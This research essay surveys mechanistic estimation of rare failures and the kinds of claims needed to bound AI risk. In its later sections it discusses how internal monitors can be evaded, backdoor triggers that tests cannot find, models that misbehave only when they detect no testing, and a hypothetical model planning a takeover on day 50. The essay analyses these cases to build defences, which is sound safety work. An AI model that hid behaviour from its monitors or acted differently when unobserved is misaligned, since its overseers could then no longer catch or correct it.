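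A mechanistic estimate is therefore not a certificate in the sense used for the other methods. A checker can rerun G on the same weights and explanation and get the same number, but this doesn't show that the number is accurate. The checker must also trust whoever produced the explanation, or repeat the training run with the explaining algorithm attached. Reading the explanation may not help, since ARC expects that it could be as large and as incomprehensible as the network.

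### Cumulant propagation

The most developed mechanistic estimator is cumulant propagation. Christiano, Neyman and Xu introduced it for arithmetic circuits and explained why they found their version inadequate. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues made it work for one class of neural networks in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026).

Cumulants are numbers that summarise a probability distribution. The first-order cumulants are the means, and the second-order ones are the variances and covariances. Cumulants of third and higher order are all zero for a Gaussian, so they measure how far the distribution is from one. The algorithm starts with the cumulants of the inputs and computes each layer's cumulants, up to a chosen order K, from those of the layer before. The estimate is the mean computed for the last layer.

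The two-neuron network from the section on formal verification, with a second layer added, is small enough to do by hand:

z₁ = x₁ + x₂, z₂ = x₁ − x₂, h₁ = ReLU(z₁), h₂ = ReLU(z₂), u = h₁ − h₂, y = ReLU(u).

This time the inputs are independent Gaussians with mean 0 and variance 1. With K = 2, the calculation goes like this:

| Values | Mean | Variance | Covariance |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁, x₂ | 0 | 1 | 0 |
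| z₁, z₂ | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| h₁, h₂ | 0.564 | 0.682 | 0 |
| u | 0 | 1.363 | |
| y | 0.466 | | |

If a layer multiplies its inputs by a matrix W, the means μ become exactly Wμ and the covariance matrix Σ becomes exactly WΣWᵀ. For the ReLUs, the algorithm treats each incoming value as Gaussian. If z is Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, then ReLU(z) has mean σ/√(2π) and ReLU(z)² has mean σ²/2. For z₁, σ is √2, so h₁ has mean 0.564 and variance 1 − 0.564² = 0.682.

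The calculation is exact up to and including the variance of u, because z₁ and z₂ are Gaussian. But u is not Gaussian, because both ReLUs are zero a quarter of the time, which makes u exactly zero. Treating it as Gaussian gives y a mean of 1.168/√(2π), or 0.466, when the true mean is 0.399. Including the fourth-order cumulant of u, which partly captures this peak at zero, lowers the estimate to 0.442. (The third-order cumulant is zero by symmetry.) The Gaussian approximation is much better in a wide network, because each neuron adds up hundreds of small contributions.

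When two neurons are correlated, the algorithm also has to estimate the covariance of their outputs. It uses a series in powers of the covariance of their inputs. If both inputs have mean 0 and variance 1, and their covariance is 0.2, the first term is 0.2 × ½ × ½ = 0.05, where each ½ is the probability that a neuron is active. The next term adds only 0.003. In random networks of width n, the covariance between different neurons is typically about 1/√n, so dropping the later terms introduces little error.

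A neuron's variance (its covariance with itself) doesn't shrink as the network gets wider, so dropping terms from it leaves a lasting error. Wu and colleagues therefore compute variances separately, and treat repeated neurons in higher-order cumulants similarly. When K is odd, they also track one number that summarises the next order up. Without these corrections, the error stopped falling as networks got wider.

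A higher K gives a more accurate estimate in wide networks but takes more computation, because at width n there are about n^K cumulants of order K. At width 256, that means about 65,000 for K = 2 and 17 million for K = 3. From K = 3 on, storing the highest-order cumulants in a compressed form reduces the running time by a factor of about n.

### Results on random networks

Wu and colleagues study multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), networks in which every neuron in one layer feeds every neuron in the next. The weights are random, as they are before training, and the inputs are Gaussian. The estimator receives the weights of one network and estimates that network's average output. The researchers then average the squared error over networks.

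Wu and colleagues prove that, for any fixed number of layers, the basic algorithm and sampling both take time of order n²/ε² to reach a squared error of order ε² as the width n grows. The compressed version takes time of order n/ε², which is faster by a factor of n, but this result requires ε² to be at most of order 1/n², the accuracy that sampling reaches with about n² samples. Both theorems also assume that ε shrinks no faster than some fixed power of 1/n, and that the activation functions are polynomials. The experiments use ReLU, which isn't a polynomial, so the theorems don't strictly cover them, though Wu and colleagues believe the theorems can be extended.

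The main experiments use ReLU networks of width 256. To find the true averages, the researchers ran each network on 2^34 (about 17 billion) random inputs. With four hidden layers, the best algorithms had a squared error 10 to 100 times lower than sampling with the same number of arithmetic operations, and in some cases the gap was larger. With two hidden layers, the error was about 1,000 times lower. Quasi-Monte Carlo sampling, which spaces its inputs more evenly than random draws, improved on ordinary sampling by a factor of 1 to 10.

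The advantage disappears in deep or narrow networks. With eight hidden layers, the algorithms did worse than sampling once K reached 4. In narrow networks, raising K could increase the error. Wu and colleagues conjecture that the error, relative to the variance of the output, is at most a constant times (L/n)^K, where L is the number of hidden layers. Doubling the depth would then multiply this bound by eight for K = 3, whereas depth doesn't affect sampling error relative to the variance. The comparison also counts arithmetic operations rather than running time, and in the current code, operations that make up a small part of the count take most of the time.

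For safety, the more important experiment is on rare events. The researchers replaced the final ReLU with a threshold that gives 1 if its input exceeds 3 and 0 otherwise, so the average output is the probability of crossing the threshold. With K = 3, the algorithm took about as much computation as 5,695 samples. Sampling with that budget is worse than guessing zero when the probability is below about 1 in 5,700. At probabilities 100 times lower, or about 1.8 in a million, the mechanistic estimates had a typical relative error of less than 30%. Sampling would need roughly six million runs to do as well. The algorithm outperformed all the alternatives tested until the probability was nearly 10,000 times below the 1 in 5,700 limit for sampling.

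The estimates also change smoothly with the weights, so training can adjust the weights to lower the estimates. A developer could in principle train a network to avoid a failure that has never appeared in a sample. As a first test, Wu and colleagues trained a network of width 8 to imitate a random one of width 16, using only mechanistic estimates of the loss. This worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training on samples. They suggest this is because the network stops being random as it learns.

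### Rare outputs of small language models

Wu and Hilton had earlier tested a simpler use of the presumption of independence on trained transformers with one, two and four layers. They estimated how often a model's top choice for the next token would be a particular rare token. They used eight kinds of random prompt, such as strings of hexadecimal characters or English words in random order, and usually 256 target tokens for each. They limited every method to about 65,000 runs, too few for most of the targets to appear even once.

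Two of the methods use importance sampling. They draw prompts from a distribution that makes the target more likely, then reweight the results to correct for the change. If a prompt is 1,000 times as likely under the new distribution, a success on it gets a weight of 1/1,000. One method changes the probability of each token in the prompt separately. The other takes a random walk through prompts, replacing one token at a time and favouring changes that raise the target's score.

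The other two methods extrapolate from the model's activations. The simpler one fits a Gaussian-style curve to the gap between the target's score and the highest score. The other, Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD), records the model's final activations on 65,536 prompts and splits each into two uncorrelated parts. It treats the parts as independent and combines every first part with every second part, which gives about 4.3 billion artificial activations. It then counts how many of these would produce the target. QLD isn't fully mechanistic, because it takes the distribution of each part from a sample.

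Wu and Hilton scored an estimate q of a true probability p by p/q − ln(p/q) − 1. An exact estimate scores 0. One that is ten times too high scores 1.4, and one that is ten times too low scores 6.7. These are the averages over the eight kinds of prompt:

| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best constant guess | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
| Curve fitted to the score gap | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
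| QLD | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| Importance sampling, separate tokens | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| Importance sampling, random walk | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

Importance sampling did best at every size. QLD improved with many more samples but levelled off at a worse score than importance sampling, which suggests that its independence assumption is the problem. Two parts of an activation can be uncorrelated and still depend on each other.

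The scores make all the methods look somewhat better than they are, because Wu and Hilton first adjusted each method's outputs with a formula fitted to the true probabilities. They made this adjustment because an estimate of zero would otherwise get an infinite penalty. Parulekar and Liu object that nobody would have those probabilities in practice, and they repeated the comparison with a score that stays finite at zero. Importance sampling often returned zero for the rarest tokens because it found no prompt that produced them, while QLD's estimates were too high, especially for those tokens.

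Parulekar and Liu's method estimates the probability of a rare event by breaking it into a series of more common ones. It starts with random activations, keeps those closest to producing the target, makes varied copies of them, and repeats. If half survive each round and it takes 30 rounds to reach the target, the estimate is 2^-30, or about one in a billion. When the score penalized overestimates and underestimates about equally, the method beat QLD on the one-layer and four-layer models and roughly tied with it on the two-layer model. QLD did better when the score penalized underestimates much more heavily, because it tends to overestimate. Parulekar and Liu say their estimates are not certified bounds. The method draws from a fitted distribution of activations, and some of the activations it reaches may not correspond to any real text.

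ARC's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* gives a reason to keep working on methods like QLD even though importance sampling performed better. Importance sampling has to find inputs that cause the failure, which is sometimes infeasible. For example, SHA-256 is a standard function that turns any input into a 256-bit string that looks random. Finding an input that produces a chosen string is infeasible, but we can easily estimate the probability that a random input produces it by treating the output as random, which gives 2^-256.

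### Do the methods extend to trained networks?

Presuming independence is most reasonable for random weights, because training has not coordinated them. Wu and colleagues say their method would not work well throughout training, and propose treating trained weights as a structured part plus a random part. The estimator would get the structured part from an explanation and handle the random part as it does now.

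ARC has made partial progress on one such case, a network with a single very wide hidden layer in which only the second layer's weights are trained. Plain cumulant propagation can fail here because the largest cumulants may no longer be the low-order ones. ARC's explanation instead consists of the coefficients of a polynomial that approximates the network. The remaining problem is to efficiently sum an infinite series built from those coefficients.

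This work is still far from applying to language models. *A Mike's-Eye View* says that ARC doesn't fully understand any non-trivial example of turning learned structure into an explanation, and that it would be "a huge red flag" if ARC kept failing to find one.

### Can they handle real data?

The theorems assume Gaussian inputs, but nobody has a formula for the prompts that people send to a chatbot. ARC accepts that some facts about the world, such as how often people ask for help with homework, can only be learned from data. It argues that relying on data for these facts is safe because nature hasn't been optimised to mislead anyone, whereas training might produce a model that misleads people. An estimator may therefore learn the input distribution from samples, as long as it analyses the model mechanistically.

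Calculating the failure rate from a distribution fitted to the sampled inputs can be more accurate than running the network on each sample. Suppose inputs are Gaussian with variance 1 and an unknown mean, which is in fact 0, and the network fails whenever the input exceeds 3. One could count the failures in a sample, or use the sample to estimate the mean and then calculate the probability of exceeding 3. For large samples, counting needs about 69 times as much data to be equally accurate. The calculation's advantage comes entirely from knowing that the distribution is Gaussian. If the distribution has a heavier tail, the calculated probability may be far too low.

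In *Low Probability Estimation* (2025), David Matolcsi, a former ARC researcher, argues that this problem is serious for real prompts. Matolcsi imagines a model that behaves catastrophically when a prompt is extremely untrue, unnecessary and unkind. Each property appears twice in 10,000 prompts. Assuming the properties are independent gives a probability of (2/10,000)³, or 8 in a trillion. If they always occur together, the true probability is 2 in 10,000, 25 million times higher. The correlation is a fact about people's prompts, so studying the model may not reveal it.

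According to Matolcsi, ARC's answer is that the estimator only needs to account for such correlations as well as the model does. He thinks this is a reasonable goal for catching a model that is planning to misbehave, but points out that it means giving up on predicting how often accidental misbehaviour will occur, because a model generally has no information about how often users will trigger it.

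### Hidden behaviour

Most cryptographers believe that any program can be rewritten so that no efficient observer can learn more from the code than from its inputs and outputs. If someone disguised a network's weights this way, no practical analysis of the finished weights could reveal a hidden failure. To get around this, ARC proposes recording each piece of structure as it forms during training, before anything can hide it. That may work for a developer who controls the whole training run, but it doesn't help someone who receives only the finished weights.

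Even an accurate estimate would not help against some triggers. Matolcsi repeats Paul Christiano's example of a model that behaves well until it sees the prime factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that nobody has factorised. Any input distribution that developers can write down today gives those factors practically zero probability. The estimated probability of catastrophe would therefore be correct, but too small to affect training. ARC acknowledges the problem and says it would need to work with distributions that nobody can efficiently sample from. Matolcsi knew of no proposed solution.

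Estimating the probability of a catastrophe also requires a program that recognises one, and a capable model might learn to fool that program. ARC hopes to deal with this problem separately, through mechanistic anomaly detection.

### Who finds the explanation?

The main version of the matching sampling principle is only that a good explanation exists. The train-and-explain version is that an algorithm can find it in about the time training takes, but nobody has such an algorithm for a deep network. ARC's best guess is that explanations will be a form of compression. Its example is AlphaZero, a game-playing network that learned without any human games. The rules of the games, the learning algorithm and a random seed completely describe the network, but using that description requires repeating the training. A useful explanation might therefore be a series of programs, each longer than the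 last but faster to run.

Under the matching sampling principle, an explanation has to cover only the structure that affects the estimate. The estimator computes the remaining details, as with the 1,024 combinations in the circuit. A search for the deepest explanation could go much further than the estimate requires. For example, if a model has learned separately that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, the search could exhaust its budget deriving a theory of gravity that the model doesn't use, and never reach the part of the model that matters for safety. The principle clarifies the goal but doesn't provide a way to find the explanation.

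Matolcsi doubts that the estimates can ever be good enough. He asks for the probability that ChatGPT, given ten random English words, writes at least 100 words ending in "I want to kill you". A text could reach that ending in so many unlikely ways that he doesn't see how to estimate their total probability. ARC's usual answer is that the estimate only has to be as good as the model's own knowledge. Matolcsi, who spent over a year at ARC, writes that he still can't explain what that means in a case like this.

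When he wrote this, ARC's only results on low probabilities were QLD, which had performed worse than importance sampling, and a theorem about a toy setting. The 2026 results weaken that part of his case, since a mechanistic estimator now outperforms sampling by a wide margin on rare events. They don't answer his main objection, because they are about random networks, which have no learned behaviour to explain.

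## Which claims the safety uses of interpretability need

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, argues that progress in interpretability would make it much easier to bound the mistakes an AI system can make. The kind of bound needed depends on its purpose. Explaining a common behaviour, limiting harm over many uses, trusting a monitor on a particular input and ruling out a hidden behaviour each require a different claim.

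### Explaining a common behaviour

A researcher who wants to know how a model usually completes a range of years needs only a distributional claim, such as one about the average or a percentile of the gap between circuit and model. A circuit that fails on a few odd prompts can still be a good explanation of the model's usual behavior.

More is needed if someone wants to use the explanation to limit how often the model fails. Let M be the model and C an explanation that can run as a program, such as a circuit. Whenever M fails, either C fails as well or the two disagree, so

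Pr[M fails] ≤ Pr[C fails] + Pr[M and C disagree].

If C never fails but disagrees with M on 2% of prompts, this argument can't prove a violation probability below 2%. Most of the disagreements may be harmless, but showing that would take a separate argument. To prove a bound of one in a million this way, C would have to match M on all but one prompt in a million. Circuits that explain 60–80% of the variance in a behaviour are far from that level of agreement.

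### Limiting harm over many uses

If each use fails with probability p, then N uses produce Np failures on average. If the uses are also independent, the chance of at least one failure is

1 − (1 − p)^N.

| Uses | Expected failures if p is one in a million | Chance of at least one | Largest p that keeps this chance below 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.1% | 1 in 100,000 |
| 1 million | 1 | 63% | 1 in 100 million |
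| 1 billion | 1,000 | Almost 100% | 1 in 100 billion |

A thousand wrong cooking times in a billion uses may be acceptable, in which case a bound of one in a million is enough. If a single failure would be a catastrophe, the developer needs the bound in the last column. Certifying a bound of one in 100 billion by random sampling would take about 300 billion runs without a failure.

Real uses aren't fully independent, because every copy of a model has the same weights. If a million people paste in the same prompt and the model always answers it the same way, either all of them see a failure or none do. The expected number of failures is still Np, but the failures cluster. The chance of at least one failure is never more than Np, however the failures cluster, so a developer who keeps Np below 1% also keeps that chance below 1%.

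Harms also differ in size. Suppose a minor harm of 1 unit occurs once in a thousand uses, and a disaster of 10 million units occurs once in a billion. The minor harm adds 0.001 units to the average harm per use and the disaster adds 0.01, so most of the average comes from an event that a test of a million uses would almost certainly miss. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes a "societal risk curve", which sets a maximum yearly frequency for harmful events of each size. Each point on the curve is a separate limit on a violation probability.

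Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that covers a million miles without a test driver having to intervene. Its failure rate is then probably below one per million miles. The usual formula for a sample with no failures gives that conclusion only 63% confidence, and the 95% upper bound is three failures per million miles. The conclusion also depends on driving conditions staying the same, and they point out that human drivers may become more aggressive around self-driving cars as they get used to them.

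### When deployment differs from the test

A limited change in the inputs can raise the violation probability only by a limited factor. If the distribution in deployment, D′, makes no input more than c times as likely as the test distribution D does, then adding up over all the failing inputs gives

Σ D′(x) ≤ Σ c·D(x) = cp.

The failure rate in deployment is therefore at most cp. The same argument works for an expected loss, because no loss is negative. Here is what it gives for p equal to one in a million:

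| Change in deployment | c | Bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 in a million |
| Medical questions rise from 2% of prompts to 60% | 30 | 30 in a million |
| A user tries 10,000 prompts from D and keeps the worst | 10,000 | 1% |
| An attacker knows a failing prompt | No useful limit | None |

The second row assumes that the medical questions stay the same and only their share changes. Such simple shifts are unusual for text, because small changes in word probabilities multiply across a prompt. If deployment makes each word in a 100-word prompt up to 10% more likely, given the words before it, the whole prompt can become 1.1^100, or about 14,000, times as likely.

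Deployment also brings inputs that D could never produce. If these make up a share η of all uses, the bound becomes cp + η, since the network might fail on every one of them. With c = 30 and η = 0.1%, the bound is about 0.103%. Nearly all of it comes from the new inputs, so a more accurate estimate of p would hardly change it.

The third row holds because a user who draws k prompts and keeps the worst can end up with a particular prompt only if at least one of the k draws produced it. The probability of that is at most k times that prompt's probability under D, so c is at most k. If an attacker searches at random, the number of attempts they can make therefore determines how far an average-case claim protects against them.

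Attackers change a prompt in whatever direction brings the model closer to failure, or copy a published one, rather than searching at random. Dalrymple and colleagues note that users got around ChatGPT's safeguards within a day of its release, even though OpenAI had spent months evaluating it.

The model can also cause the problem itself. If it misbehaves only when it detects no signs of testing, all the failing inputs lie outside the test distribution, so the measured violation probability is zero and c is infinite. Testers can remove the signs they know about, but the density-ratio bound applies only if they remove every sign that the model uses.

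### Trusting a monitor on a particular input

An internals monitor reads a model's activations as the model runs and flags requests that show signs of trouble. Suppose one request in a million leads to harm, and the monitor flags 99% of these requests and 1% of the harmless ones. Out of a billion requests, 1,000 are harmful, and the monitor misses 10 of them. It also flags about 10 million harmless requests. A flagged request has about a one in 10,000 chance of being harmful, compared with about one in 100 million for an unflagged request.

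These figures are enough to decide how many people to hire to review the flags. But they describe groups of requests, and someone who has to act on one request needs to know about that request. The 99% detection rate is an average over the harmful requests in a test set, so it is little help if the sender may have designed the request to fool the monitor. An attacker can reduce the detection rate to zero by sending only requests like the 1% that the monitor missed, which makes them just a hundred times as common among harmful requests as they were in the test set.

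Trusting the monitor on a given input therefore requires a claim about that input. A local robustness proof for the monitor would show that small changes to the activations can't alter its verdict, but not that the verdict is right. A compact proof comes closer to showing that the verdict is right if the input belongs to one of the groups that passed the proof's checks, but researchers have such proofs only for very small networks.

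Adding a monitor to a model that is already fairly safe multiplies the protection if the two fail independently. Dalrymple and colleagues describe this reasoning with fault trees, diagrams that engineers use to calculate how failures combine. If two redundant components each fail at most once in n uses, and do so independently, both fail together at most once in n² uses. With n = 10,000, that is one in 100 million. Without independence, the guarantee is only one in 10,000, because every input that defeats the model might also defeat the monitor.

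It is doubtful that a monitor that reads the model's own activations makes errors independently of the model. If the model misclassifies a dangerous request as harmless, its activations may represent the request as harmless, and the monitor will make the same mistake. A monitor could do better when the model correctly classifies the request as dangerous but complies anyway, since the activations may then contain evidence of the danger that is missing from the answer.

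### Ruling out a hidden behaviour

Suppose someone has trained a model to misbehave whenever a prompt contains a particular string of 20 random letters. There are about 2 × 10^28 such strings. If the trigger can appear only when 20 randomly drawn letters happen to match it, the violation probability is about 5 × 10^-29, far below any limit in the table of uses. But anyone who knows the string can trigger the behaviour every time.

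Ruling out a hidden behaviour requires a worst-case claim that covers every input the model could receive, including retrieved documents and notes saved from earlier conversations. Input-output tests generally can't establish this claim, because a hidden behaviour can be practically impossible to detect without knowing its trigger.

Showing that a hidden behaviour exists takes much less evidence than showing that none exists, since one example is enough. A method that finds half of all hidden behaviours can be valuable to an auditor, even though a model may still have hidden behaviours when the method finds none.

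### Guaranteed safe AI and its critics

Dalrymple and colleagues argue that powerful AI systems should come with quantitative guarantees, as aircraft and nuclear power plants do. Their approach, which they call guaranteed safe AI, has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect the world, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier shows that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

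The guarantee can be a worst-case proof, a sound upper bound on the probability of a violation, or an estimate of such a bound that becomes correct as the verifier uses more computation. Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers from level 0 to level 10. A standard set of tests is at level 2, and automated searches for failures begin at level 4. Level 9 is a sound bound on the probability of failure, or a proof that the probability is zero, and level 10 also requires a proof that people can read and check. The paper's minimum for a strong guarantee is level 8, where a verifier can stop at any time and output how much of the space of possibilities it has yet to cover.

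Every guarantee depends on the accuracy of the world model. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a plan of n steps that provably meets the specification in the model will meet it in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. With an error rate of 0.1% per step, the guaranteed probability falls to about 37% over 1,000 steps.

This approach may make it unnecessary to rule out hidden behaviours in the network. The verifier can check each output before it has any effect, so a harmful plan fails the check whatever caused the network to produce it. The network need not become any easier to interpret. A clever system might still hide something in an output that passes. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, an essay by one of the approach's advocates, proposes requiring a proof that the output is the only correct one. The system could then only give that answer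 or decline to answer, which limits its influence to one bit of information.

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing library, argues in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that even a small language model, with a few billion weights, is far too large for verification tools. The largest network in VNN-COMP 2026 had 138 million weights. Checking outputs instead of weights avoids this objection but not his other main one, that a world model only shifts the problem to showing that the model matches reality well enough.

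Advocates reply that a world model can be sound without being exact. A model that only places a temperature below 50 degrees may be true and sufficient even if nobody can predict the exact temperature. A separate program can also monitor the system in operation and switch to a more cautious controller if reality departs from the model.

The two sides disagree most sharply about machines that make DNA. Hatfield-Dodds thinks that proving a sequence safe for humans would take roughly a thousand years of progress in microbiology. For viruses, *In response to critiques* proposes the easier check of modeling how each viral protein interacts with each protein on the surface of human cells. If no interaction can get the virus into a cell, the virus can't infect anyone. This check would also reject some useful gene therapies, and the essay accepts that it is beyond current capabilities. The proposal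 shows how a cautious specification can replace a prediction of everything that happens in the body, but not that anyone can carry out the check soon.

For language models, the specification is a bigger obstacle than the verifier. A worst-case claim needs a set of inputs and a definition of failure. The set could be every text up to a given length, but then the definition has to settle what counts as failure on each one. Dalrymple and colleagues explain that this is hard for a chatbot that should never give harmful advice, because whether advice does harm depends on many facts about the world and people disagree about borderline cases. One could instead forbid advice that the chatbot believes to be harmful, but verifying this would require a reliable way to read its beliefs. Interpretability would then be part of the specification, and if the beliefs were misread, even a correct proof would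 not show that the chatbot avoids such advice.

Critics and advocates partly agree on the limits of formal verification. Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* says readers should not expect proofs that a chatbot will never misinform anyone. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* concedes that formally specifying safety for natural language seems intractable, and recommends the approach for domains that scientists understand well, such as electrical grids and supply chains. A commenter on the latter goes further, dismissing the idea that anyone will specify and verify non-trivial safety properties. The commenter calls monitoring for anomalies an excellent idea, but points out that a real guarantee would make it unnecessary.

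The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) runs the main research programme in this area, Safeguarded AI, which has since moved towards problems with clearer specifications. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that because AI was advancing faster than expected, the programme dropped a plan to fund a team developing specialised AI systems and expanded its work on tools for mathematical proof. His leading idea for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall. Ammann writes in *Safeguarded AI* (2026) that an international agreement to deploy powerful AI only behind verified "gatekeepers" is now less likely to come in time. The programme now aims to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity.

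A firewall is easier to specify than a helpful conversation, and a proof about it is useful no matter who attacks it. But the worst-case claim covers only the firewall, not the AI system that attacks it or wrote its code.

### Claims about all of a model's features

Chris Olah, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, observes in *Interpretability Dreams* (2023) that safety calls for claims about the model itself, such as "a model will never lie", whereas machine learning usually deals with expected values over a distribution. Nobody can check every input, but Olah proposes that researchers could check every feature if they had a complete list of the features that a model's activations can represent.

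A model needs some representation of lies to write a detective story or spot a fraud. The useful claim would therefore be that no feature related to deception feeds into the circuits that determine what the model tells its user, rather than that no feature represents lying. This is a worst-case claim about the parts of the model, made without reference to any distribution of inputs.

Turning a list of a network's features into a claim about its behaviour takes two more steps. First, the list has to be complete, because a hidden behaviour could use whatever part of the activations the list leaves out. Second, the proof has to cover the circuits that combine features as well as the features themselves, because a trigger could consist of several ordinary features that are harmless separately. A list of 1,000 features is short enough to read, but there are about 3 × 10^41 ways for 20 of them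 to be active at once.

A major obstacle to a complete list of a network's features is superposition, in which the network represents more features than it has neurons by letting them overlap. Olah calls the idea of making such a list vague and highly speculative, and says it depends on solving superposition and scaling interpretability to large models. Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown* (2026) quotes him as saying that a large fraction of a network may be "effectively unobservable dark matter".

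Attempts to list features have had mixed results. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* (2026) reports that different teams found different features in the same model. Some features turned out to be vaguer than they first seemed. One that researchers had labelled "God" could respond to any vaguely religious or awe-inspiring text, and even to text with no logical connection to God. A claim about every feature on such a list would depend on who made the list and how they chose the labels.

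More recent work is more encouraging. Zvi Mowshowitz's *I Can See Everything* (2026) discusses Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire, who argues that researchers had misread the main evidence for superposition. Cammarata treated each neuron's positive and negative activations as separate "poles". In a preliminary audit of the language model Qwen3-32B, he estimated that about 90% of these poles have one main function. Mowshowitz considers the result important but doesn't think it means that interpretability will soon be solved.

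The estimate is also an average over neurons, whereas Olah's hope requires a claim about all of them. Cammarata puts another 7% of poles in a second category, which leaves about 3% in neither. In a network with a million neurons, and so two million poles, that would be 60,000 poles, enough to hold a hidden behaviour. Even a pole with one main function may have smaller secondary ones. The result makes a complete list more plausible, but it doesn't show that any list is complete, as a worst-case claim would require.

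### Is partial evidence enough?

Some interpretability researchers now aim for less than a complete account of a network. According to Anthropic's web page for its interpretability team, the team began by mapping models' internal mechanisms and now increasingly applies its methods to real models. One aim is to find problems that are hard to see from outside, such as a difference between a model's stated reasoning and the reasoning it uses.

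The talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* argues for choosing tasks on which researchers can test whether their methods help with the safety problems of today's models. One of its case studies is Anthropic's work on evaluation awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5. Even incomplete evidence that a model recognises a test is useful, because developers then know that the model's good behaviour in the test may not carry over to deployment.

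Simple arithmetic supports this position. If a model would cause 1,000 failures in a billion uses and a monitor stops half of them, it prevents 500 failures without any worst-case claim. Partial evidence can also lower the probability that a hidden behaviour exists. Suppose developers think there is a 10% chance that a model has one, and that an audit would find it half the time. By Bayes' rule, an audit that finds nothing lowers the probability to

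0.1 × 0.5 / (1 − 0.1 × 0.5) ≈ 5.3%.

A second, independent audit of the same quality would lower it to 2.7%, and a single audit that finds 90% of hidden behaviours would lower it to 1.1%.

The weak point is the detection rate. Auditors can measure it by planting behaviours in test models and counting how many they find, but this gives an average over planted behaviours. A real one may be harder to find, especially if it has been selected for that. An attacker might do this deliberately, and training could do it by accident if developers penalise a model whenever the monitor flags it, because the model can then score well either by behaving better or by misbehaving in ways the monitor misses. A second audit that tends to miss the same behaviours would add almost no evidence.

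Partial evidence must also be better than what developers could get without interpretability. According to Astral Codex Ten, attempts to use feature maps for practical tasks such as lie detection generally did no better than simpler methods.

Partial evidence works best against accidental failures, because nothing has shaped them to avoid the monitor and catching any of them reduces the harm. A good average detection rate supports a much weaker conclusion about hidden behaviour that someone has designed or that training has selected. Advocates of worst-case guarantees have this second kind of failure in mind, so they and those who accept partial evidence are partly arguing about different dangers.

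### Explaining the average, then flagging exceptions

Mechanistic anomaly detection is an attempt to get protection on individual inputs from an explanation of average behaviour. Mark Xu, a researcher at ARC, described it in an interview with Daniel Filan, who hosts a podcast on AI safety research. It works like this:

1. Collect a large set of inputs on which the model does nothing catastrophic.
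2. Find an explanation of why it behaves well on them.
3. For each new input in deployment, check whether the same explanation still applies.
4. If it doesn't, flag the input, and take the model offline or retrain it.

Factories do something similar when they reject any product whose measurements are far from normal, without defining every possible defect. Xu's method applies this idea to the model's reasoning rather than its outputs, which may look fine even when something has gone badly wrong. For example, a model might hack the cameras so they still show people as healthy after it has harmed them. The pictures would look the same as in training, but the model's reasons for expecting them would differ.

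Filan raises the case of a model that checks the date every day and plans to take over on day 50, but is trained only up to day 40. A careless explanation of its good behaviour would be "it follows its plan", which is still true on day 50. Xu replies that a proper explanation has to include why the plan did no harm during training, which is that the check "is it before day 50?" always came out true. On day 50 the check comes out false, so the explanation fails and the monitor flags the input, even if nobody knew what the model would do next.

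If the explanation guarantees good behaviour on every input where it applies, then the monitor flags every input on which the model behaves badly. This would be a worst-case claim, but developers would have to prove only that the explanation implies good behaviour, not that the model behaves well on every input. The monitor would handle the remaining inputs. ARC's explanations don't yet provide this guarantee, because they are designed to account for an average.

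Xu divides the problem into two halves. In the first, new inputs come from the same distribution as the clean set, and the monitor can flag any result that never occurred on that set. If a check gave the same result on all n clean inputs, the chance that the next input is the first exception is at most 1/(n + 1), since each of the n + 1 inputs is equally likely to be the exception. With a million clean inputs, that check should raise a false alarm on at most about one input in a million.

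A real monitor would need many checks. By the same argument, a monitor with 10,000 checks could raise false alarms on up to 1% of inputs, or 10 million in a billion uses. Developers can lower this rate by collecting more clean inputs. The method also relies on the clean set containing no bad behaviour, because the monitor would accept any such behaviour as normal.

In the second half of the problem, deployment differs from training, and flagging everything new no longer works. If a model was trained before 2024, a check on the year will fail on every request once 2024 arrives. Xu hopes the right explanation will not be affected by such changes. A model that has learned to add can use the same method on larger numbers than it has ever seen, and the monitor should accept this. Likewise, a model working as a journalist should be able to report on an unexpected coup in its usual way. The monitor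 should flag it only if it starts to invent news or cover up the coup.

Filan doubts that this distinction will hold up. If an AI system is in charge of an army that mutinies for the first time, it has to think about problems it has never considered, so its reasoning is new at a detailed level. The reasoning counts as normal if we describe it more generally, as applying the same principles to a new problem. But a description that general might also cover a model that has always waited for a chance to take over and now has one. Xu calls this an "extremely valid objection".

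An input's improbability doesn't show whether it breaks the explanation for a model's good behaviour, because almost any long prompt is extremely improbable. In ARC's example, a catastrophe needs three rare conditions at once. If the explanation is that the three conditions practically never occur together, an input that meets all three clearly breaks it. An input that meets two is also very surprising, with a probability of one in a trillion if the conditions are independent, but it is harmless. A formal definition of what breaks an explanation would have to separate these two cases without relying on knowledge of which one is dangerous, and ARC doesn't yet have a definition of an explanation from which to derive it.
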